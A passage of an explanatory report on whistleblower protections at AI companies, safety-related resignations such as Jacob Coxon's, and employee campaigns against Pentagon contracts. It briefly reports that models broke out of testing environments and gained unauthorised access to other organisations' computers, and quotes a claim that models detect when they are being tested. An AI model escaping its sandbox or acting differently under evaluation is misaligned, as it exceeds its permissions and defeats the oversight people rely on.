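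The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI judges the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company and finds that it fully or partly meets 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But the policy gives someone in the engineer's position no route of appeal. OpenAI also doesn't say how independent Compliance is of its executives, or whether she could go to court to enforce its promise not to retaliate, beyond the rights the law already gives her.

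The other companies have published less. The table combines OpenAI's policy, companies' 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, and AIWI's January 2026 review.

| Company | Published policy | Who it covers | Where they can report | Who handles a report | Covers a danger that breaks no rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Staff, contractors and others working for it | Managers, Compliance, anonymous hotline, authorities | Compliance, with subject experts | Yes |
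| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its own safety policy | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers, research partners | Anonymous channel, authorities | Not stated in the survey | Yes, according to its survey answers |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers, research partners | Board, ethics officer, compliance, legal, personnel, an independent third party, authorities | Board committee, legal and personnel departments | Yes, according to its survey answers |
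| xAI | No | Not stated in the survey | Managers, legal, personnel, authorities | Legal and compliance department | No, only breaches of law |
| Meta | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic told the institute that its internal policy covered credible safety concerns even when nobody had violated a specific rule. The policy it later published is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers failures to comply with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on testing and safeguards. The engineer's company has followed its rules, so the published policy wouldn't help her. She would have to rely on the internal policy, which outsiders can't check against the company's description.

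Companies' survey answers can also overstate their protections. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that the people who handle reports could investigate independently and hire outside experts without approval. Yet OpenAI's published policy, written the following year, provides only an informal review of safety concerns. OpenAI also chose the most protective answer to a question about disclosures to outsiders, which mentioned journalists as an example, but its accompanying note refers only to government agencies.

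AIWI has campaigned for all the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then figures on how many reports they receive, what happens to those reports and whether the people who made them are still employed. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists no company that has published such figures. There is some precedent for the request, since slightly more than half of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing. Transformer reported that one AI company replied to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

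Some insiders told AIWI that they didn't know their employer's procedure and felt uncomfortable asking about it. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it, not dismissal. AIWI quotes these people anonymously and doesn't say how many it surveyed, so they may not be typical. But their fear is hard to address with any policy. OpenAI forbids subtle retaliation, such as isolating someone who has complained, but doesn't count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. An engineer who gets a poor review four months after her report would struggle to prove that it was retaliation.

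### California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American state law with whistleblower protection written for AI. It applies to companies that have begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover the most advanced models.

The law protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. Section 1107 of the California Labor Code limits this group to people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer trains models, so she probably falls outside it. She could argue that she was "addressing" risk if, for example, she once spent a month fixing a fault that the risk team had found. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope ambiguous. She might learn whether the law covered her only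 after losing her job. SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a wider definition of employees.

If a friend on the risk team shares the engineer's view, that friend may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with power to investigate. The friend needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A biological weapon could easily do that. But the definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, so the company might answer that the model's instructions were already available in textbooks.

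Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. The release in the example is three weeks away, so the first update could come after the release.

Employees outside the risk team have a different protection. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for laboratory staff, explains that any California employee may report a suspected breach of state or federal law. SB 53 makes many safety promises legally binding, because a large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time it fails to follow it. If the company had promised four weeks of biological testing and done two, the engineer could report that and be protected, but here the company did what it promised. Most staff therefore have less to report if a company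 keeps its promises vague.

Even an employee with full whistleblower protection can't stop a release she warns about. She can send her warning to the attorney general, but the law only prevents her employer from punishing her for sending it. If the release is legal, officials may have no grounds to block it.

### The European Union

Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblowing directive has also applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects people whose employment contracts fall under EU law, along with former employees, job applicants, contractors and several other groups. They can report inside the company or to a national authority. The European AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, opened an online tool for confidential reports in November 2025.

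Like California's general rule, the directive protects reports of breaches, but European law also requires the companies that make the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. An engineer in Dublin could argue that releasing a model that makes biological weapons easier to build violates that requirement, even if the company has followed all its own procedures. She would need reasonable grounds, but not proof. A concern that would be only a disagreement about risk in California might therefore count as a suspected breach in Ireland.

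European law may also protect her if she goes to the press. This applies if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, or if she has good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up from the authority. With a release three weeks away, she might try to argue that the danger is imminent, but she would be taking a considerable legal risk because a court could later disagree.

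The engineer in California can't use the directive, but she may get some help from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, and Meta has not. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information from their work about serious risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it. The wording doesn't require that the risk involve a breach of law or that the person have a European contract. But the companies made this promise to a regulator, and it doesn't clearly give an American employee grounds to sue.

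### The federal bill

Congress has considered a national law but hasn't passed one. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Twenty-two organisations later supported it in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* still showed no further action in June 2026. The law firm Steptoe (2026) didn't include it in a list of enacted federal AI laws updated in August. The bill was apparently still waiting in December, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

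The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did support SB 53, however.

The federal bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever team they work on. They could report to Congress, the US attorney general, a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, or someone with authority inside the company. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. She could win her job back, twice her lost pay and compensation for other damage.

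The bill would finally cover the engineer, but she might still lose because of how it describes the dangers she can report. It protects reports of breaches of federal law, and of a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that she would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. No comparable federal statute requires her to show that the response was inadequate, and the bill doesn't define an appropriate one. Her employer would point to the tests and the committee. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want Congress to delete the phrase about failing to respond appropriately.

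In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin proposes protecting people who report that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. She cites complaints that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. This protection would be useful, but it wouldn't help the engineer, whose company followed its procedures.

The bill is also unclear about whether back pay includes equity. Suppose an employee earns $300,000 in salary and $500,000 in shares each year, and loses a year's pay after an illegal dismissal. If a court counts only salary, double back pay comes to $600,000, which is $200,000 less than she lost. If it counts the shares, she receives $1.6 million. She could claim other damages, but Gitau and colleagues note that courts have often treated lost equity as speculative. Someone with millions in unvested shares would have to decide whether to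 speak before knowing how a judge would value those shares.

The bill would not protect some of the people best placed to notice a danger. Researchers at outside organisations test models for the companies before release, often without a paid contract, and are neither employees nor contractors of those companies. Foreign staff would have only partial protection, because the bill does not address immigration status. An engineer on a work visa who lost her job could also lose her right to stay in the United States.

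It also doesn't protect someone who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would protect them when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The engineer could then speak to a reporter if Compliance closed her case and the release went ahead. The amendment would give her by law roughly what the thirteen signers had asked the companies to grant voluntarily.

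## Resignations over safety and what followed them

An employee who objects to a release through official channels without success can still resign. Most who resign for this reason leave quietly, but a few have announced that they were leaving over safety. The reaction has ranged from a few days of news coverage to a call for a special session of Congress.

### What a resignation can do

A resignation can restrain a company by depriving it of skills it needs, giving outsiders new information, or leading colleagues who stay to act differently.

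When a researcher resigns over safety, the loss of their skills usually matters less to the company than one might expect. Employees have leverage only until they leave, because giving in afterwards won't bring them back. The company may still change course if it thinks others will resign too.

The effect of a resignation also depends on what the person worked on. Suppose a company has 40 researchers working on safety and 400 making its models more capable, and ten people leave each group in protest. The company loses a quarter of its safety researchers but only a fortieth of the others. It can release its next model almost on schedule, with less safety work done on it. Many of the most worried people work in safety groups, so their resignations can make a company less careful.

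Outsiders learn most from a resignation when the person leaving reveals specific, checkable facts. Such disclosures are rarer than the publicity suggests. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). People listened because he was one of the field's most famous scientists. He didn't reveal any misconduct at Google, and said the company had acted responsibly.

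### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that July, an unusually concrete commitment to safety research.

Both leaders resigned within hours of each other in mid-May 2024, six months after the staff had brought Sam Altman back. Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote a friendly farewell message expressing confidence that OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence, but he did not explain in it why he was leaving.

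Leike was much blunter. In a series of posts on X on May 17, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. His team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In the best-known line, which Lichtenberg quotes, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By that day OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other research groups, saying this would integrate safety work more closely with the rest of its research.

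Leike's complaint about computing power was valuable because it concerned a public promise that reporters could check. Without his posts, outsiders would have had little reason to ask whether the team had received the 20 percent it was promised. Fortune soon reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

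OpenAI lost expertise that supported caution when two of its leading safety researchers resigned. It then broke up their team, while the groups that trained its products carried on. Leike, one of the two, joined Anthropic less than two weeks later and continued his work there rather than at OpenAI, which he had criticised.

On May 28 OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member at first, which made it a weak check on him. He left that September, when OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee with the power to delay a model's release. The timing suggests that public criticism contributed to this formal change towards caution. But outsiders can't tell how much of it Leike caused, because his posts appeared on the same day as the first report on OpenAI's exit agreements, and the company had just begun to train a new frontier model, which is a natural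 time to set up such a committee. The committee also didn't restore the computing power for long-term safety research that Leike had complained of losing.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on February 9, 2026. His public letter said that the "world is in peril" and, according to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*, listed AI and bioweapons among several interconnected crises. The same article reports that he planned to study poetry and practise "courageous speech". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) also quotes his complaint of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

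That could be a serious accusation against a company founded to be careful, but Sharma didn't identify a test that Anthropic had skipped or a decision it had got wrong, so reporters and regulators had nothing to check. Later that month Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control its models' risks, and defended the change with the race argument. Sharma's departure didn't prevent this change, and there is no evidence that it affected the decision at all.

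Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week for different reasons. She left on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in a New York Times guest essay headlined "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." Hitzig feared that a company dependent on advertising would be tempted to exploit what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs.

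Hitzig's complaint was more specific than Sharma's, and ordinary users could understand it without having a view on superintelligence. But it came too late to prevent the tests. To satisfy her, OpenAI would have had to give up a source of income it had already decided to develop, and losing one researcher mattered little by comparison.

Hitzig was worried about manipulation by advertisers, and Sharma about much more than AI. News reports often group their resignations with Leike's as warnings about AI safety, but the three shouldn't all be counted as warnings about extinction. Others, such as Caitlin Kalinowski of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, left over military contracts.

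### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent more than two years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had considered Anthropic the more cautious company and was leaving the industry.

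Unlike Leike and Sharma, Coxon helped to make models more capable, so his departure took skill away from the work he considered dangerous. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and the company could probably manage without him.

He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan quotes him as saying that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly. He also said that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

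According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure the researchers were under, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems. He didn't claim that the safety work was fake. In a post quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, he suggested that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

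The next day he gave an interview to Axios, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people at the company justify pushing ahead. He said models can now detect when someone is testing them, and called this a daily fact of working with them.

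Coxon told outsiders how people inside the companies talk about the danger, but he didn't reveal a hidden accident or a broken rule. The AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the extinction forecast altogether but still thinks the posts shed useful light on what staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. He adds that Coxon was in a position to speak to some of his own claims but not others. Someone who works on pretraining learns what colleagues think and how fast models are improving, but gains no special insight into the odds of extinction by 2030.

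Coxon was also harder to dismiss as self-interested because of when he left. Anthropic employees' equity began to vest after six months, and he left after four, giving up a future fortune. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He did keep his equity in OpenAI. Sceptics pointed out that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. This suggests that he planned his announcement carefully, as most people would, but it is no evidence that what he said was false.

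### The reach and the replies

MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Most other reports give 100 million views, which can count the same person several times, so the number of people may have been much lower. paddo recorded 169 million views of the first post by September 13. Earlier resignation posts drew far fewer views, with Lichtenberg giving 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's.

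Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He described the risk from current models as low.

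Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, researchers had no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

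Hubinger's number wasn't unusual among specialists. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But few members of the public read expert surveys, and a senior employee who says such a thing about his own company's product, under his own name, is much harder to ignore.

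paddo thinks these replies explain why the posts spread so far, since staff had said little after earlier resignations. The replies must have helped, though they can't be the whole explanation, because the posts were also spreading quickly by themselves. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that the message was old and that people were finally frightened enough to believe it. If so, the same seven posts might have sunk without trace a year earlier.

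### What changed in the following weeks

Politicians reacted first. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

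The people who set the congressional timetable were less persuaded. The House had four more working days before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. President Donald Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

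Anthropic's Dario Amodei told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He and other company leaders called for a slowdown that month, although Amodei's version didn't involve halting model training. By the end of September the US and China had begun a dialogue on AI and the companies were discussing whether to audit one another, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The White House accord on safety controls and audits came on September 29.

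In October, New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify alongside representatives of the big companies at a hearing on proposed AI safeguards (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Of everything that followed his resignation, this invitation is the most clearly linked to it.

### What was already happening

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) comes close to treating all of this as one man's achievement. It says his resignation got three senators from opposite ends of the debate to back the same legislation, after a decade of hearings and vetoed bills had failed to do so.

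But much had happened before September 8. In July OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to other organisations' computers without permission. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* made the break-ins its main story. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. At the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of development. In August OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed it under tighter controls.

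The pauses are the most concrete acts of restraint in this episode, but they came before Coxon's resignation and so can't have been a response to it. They also didn't last. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than anything it had released. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were already preparing their bill to suspend advanced AI development when Coxon resigned.

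The break-ins probably helped cause Coxon's resignation as well as the alarm, since Mills reports that he pointed to the summer's incidents as evidence of the danger. They also gave his warning more weight than Leike's and Sharma's had, because voters will take the idea that AI might escape human control more seriously a few weeks after an AI has broken into a company.

Even so, the break-ins were almost two months old by the second week of September, so something more recent must have set off the surge in attention that week. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, attribute it to Coxon's post and say that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. Most plausibly, the summer's events had already worried people, and Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies gave them something to react to. Without Coxon, many of the same politicians might have spoken up later, after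 the next incident, and perhaps in smaller numbers.

He seems to have had much less influence on the companies' conduct. Anthropic's leaders expressed agreement, which required little of them, but they didn't adopt the temporary ban he had suggested. The September accord did commit companies to something, but pressure to do so also came from several governments, thousands of employees and two alarming accidents.

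Some evidence suggests that researchers can influence their companies' political activity. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which retells a report by Axios, describes researchers who criticise their employers in public and push executives towards stronger safety measures and more government oversight. Its example is that OpenAI's Greg Brockman abandoned plans for an additional $25 million payment, which the article treats as part of the companies' political strategy. If staff pressure caused that decision, the pressure came from researchers who still worked at OpenAI and could still leave.

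### The case for staying

Some of Coxon's critics shared his fears. *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) accepts that resigning publicly attracts attention but doubts that it achieves much else. It argues that, unless Anthropic was ignoring him completely, everyone would have been better off if he had stayed and helped the company deal with the dangers.

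The usual argument for staying is that the people hired to replace those who resign may care less about safety. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about safety. If 50 of them resign and only one in ten of their replacements shares their concern, the company then has 155 worried researchers. The next time managers ask whether a model is ready, 45 fewer people might say no. The loss is smaller if new recruits tend to think like the people they replace, as Roy Bahat believes.

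A large company also consists of groups that make separate decisions and may respond differently to a researcher's concerns. One group decides how to train a model, another handles security, and others write policy or approve releases. A researcher who has no hope of changing the company's strategy may still persuade one team to use a safer training method. It takes time at the company to learn which groups will listen, and someone who leaves after four months has hardly started to find out.

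These arguments are strongest for people who do safety research that wouldn't otherwise happen, and much weaker for someone in Coxon's job. A pretraining researcher who thinks more capable models are the danger should expect that doing the job well makes things worse, and that a slightly less skilled replacement would be an improvement.

### The case for leaving

People who favour leaving reply that worried researchers add to the danger by staying, however good their research is. Companies tell governments and the public that they can build superintelligence responsibly because they employ people who work on controlling it, so those people lend the project respectability whether they mean to or not. If they all resigned together and explained why, legislators would find it much harder to believe that the companies had the problem under control.

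Even if researchers worried about extinction resigned, many alignment staff might remain. A lot of everyday product work, such as making a model follow instructions or stop flattering its users, also loosely counts as alignment, and most people who do it aren't thinking about extinction and wouldn't leave. A company could point to them and tell a legislator, without quite lying, that hundreds of staff still worked on alignment.

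Researchers who stay also risk being gradually persuaded of the company's view. Holly Elmore's warning that influence runs from the company to the employee is hard to test, because people who change their minds usually say they learned something. But the effect doesn't have to be strong to matter. Suppose 100 worried researchers decide to stay until they see a clear reason to leave, and each year 15 percent of those still worried adopt the company's view. After four years, about as long as an equity grant takes to vest, only 52 would still be worried, and the other 48 would no longer see the crisis they had been waiting for as a crisis if it came.

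The 15 percent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the true one. Some researchers will also become more worried as they learn more. This seems to have happened to Coxon, and Marks's remark about senior employees suggests that it has happened to others. But staying can fail even if a researcher remains worried, because a person can go on believing that the work may kill everyone and still decide every year that it is a bad time to leave.

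A researcher can reduce that risk by living on much less than the salary, keeping close friends outside the company, and writing down in advance which decisions would make them resign. Giving the list to somebody who will remember it also helps. Few people seem to publish such lists, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has made a decision that its employees once considered grounds for resigning.

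### Staying and speaking publicly

Hubinger kept his job but agreed with Coxon in public. According to Stanciuc, both men faced the same reasoning about competitors, but only Hubinger found it good enough to keep working under.

Researchers who speak out while staying in their jobs avoid much of the loss that comes with resigning. The company keeps their skills, managers can still hear their objections, and the public learns what they think. Their colleagues may also find it easier to speak. Many employees keep quiet because everybody else does, and couldn't name anything that would happen to them if they spoke. If a dozen respected people in one company casually said that they would prefer a worldwide halt, that could become an ordinary thing to say at work, and eventually perhaps for a chief executive to say.

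Employers tolerate public criticism from researchers up to a point. A large company may well let a researcher post a worrying opinion on X, but stop approving podcast appearances if the researcher keeps using them to criticise the industry. Senior managers may also come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and listen to them less on difficult decisions. A researcher who mainly hopes to influence two or three executives might do more good with a blunt internal memo than with a public statement. But if outsiders hear only the cheerful, technical parts of the researcher's views, they will think things are going better than the researcher does.

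People who stay also face a credibility problem. Listeners often conclude that nobody who truly expected a technology to carry a one in ten chance of extinction would keep working on it. A researcher can consistently answer that they want every company to stop, including their own, and keep working only because the others haven't. Saying "this technology is risky" doesn't convey that position. The clearer statement, "Please stop all of us, including me," is much more awkward for an employer to hear.

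Coxon had given up his job and his Anthropic equity, so it was hard to accuse him of promoting the company, but he was a recent hire who didn't work on safety. Hubinger, whom Anthropic still paid, had a reason to defend the company, but he was also the person best placed to know whether Coxon was right about the state of its safety research.

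## Campaigns against military contracts, 2018 to 2026

Employees who oppose a military contract ask for something specific, whereas general warnings about AI let the company decide how to respond. The company either signs the contract or doesn't, so outsiders can tell much more easily who won. Google's staff won such a dispute in 2018 and lost a similar one in 2026.

### Project Maven

In 2018 Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Google had kept quiet about its role, and thousands of employees protested when they found out. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), they objected to Google being in the business of war and feared the work could lead to battlefield deaths. Management resisted at first, but after several employees resigned and the protest grew, Google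 decided not to renew the contract.

Google also published AI principles that year, promising not to build AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people or for surveillance that violated international norms. According to Demis Hassabis, whom Turner quotes, the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Hassabis and Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, signed the same pledge.

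The employees restrained Google more than they restrained the Pentagon. Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. But Bloomberg reports that the dispute set back the Pentagon's efforts to develop military AI.

On February 4, 2025, less than seven years after making the promise, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later said that the principles had not changed.

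### Anthropic refuses

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose without a company veto. Anthropic's existing military contract prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Citing a later court opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and demanded that Anthropic accept the new terms by February 27, and that Anthropic refused on February 26.

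Defence officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models, or to label the company a supply chain risk. They carried out the second threat. Hegseth made the formal finding on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies, to stop adversaries from sabotaging American military systems.

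Anthropic challenged the supply chain risk label in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude so that it wouldn't do work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

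In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). If the ruling stands, any company whose staff persuade it to insist on limits will have to consider that officials may treat those limits as a security risk.

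### Letters and a court brief

In the week of Anthropic's refusal, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the time, and the signers accused it of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in".

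The signers were right that each company had a much better reason to refuse if it expected the other to refuse too. If Google and OpenAI both refused, the Pentagon would have to bargain with all three companies or do without their models. If OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, the military would have a leading model anyway, and Google could lose business and be punished as Anthropic was without preventing anything. The signers hoped to create the expectation of a joint refusal by showing each workforce where the other stood. But Google's executives needed to know what OpenAI's executives would do, and they could learn little about that from a list of OpenAI employees.

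The letter also had very little time to have an effect. At 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on February 26, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the next day. By February 28, 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI had signed (Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026)). The total was nearly 900 by March 10, so more than 200 people signed after OpenAI had already made its deal.

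A coalition of unions and campaign groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published a second letter on February 27. They also urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands, and asked them to tell staff about contracts with immigration agencies.

On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting it. Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, was among them. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. It is hard to attribute the brief to self-interest, because the penalty could have sent Anthropic's customers to the signers' own employers. Microsoft filed its own brief supporting Anthropic, but Google didn't.

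### OpenAI signs, then changes the contract

OpenAI reached its deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, although it had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. The next day it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. If no such rule covered a particular weapon, the clause would not prohibit the use.

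OpenAI relied partly on technical limits to close that gap. It would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which the deal didn't allow.

The surveillance clause had a more obvious gap because it mostly restated existing law. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented such surveillance "misleading at best". The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the limits would hold.

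Some OpenAI employees objected, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. On March 2 the company announced additional contract terms that bar the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use the models. Sam Altman later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

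OpenAI's amendment was the clearest concession any company made in 2026 to critics of its military work. Three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI added wording that addressed the gap critics had pointed out, though it left the weapons clause unchanged. It had just described the original as having more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI work, so it had no obvious reason to reopen the text without the backlash. But employees were only part of that backlash, and nobody outside the company can separate their influence from that of angry customers.

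Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work for about 16 months, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. She wrote that domestic surveillance without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without a human's approval were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) also quotes her as saying AI has an important role in national security and that she had deep respect for Altman. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its limits clear, and it kept the contract.

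### One researcher's campaign inside Google

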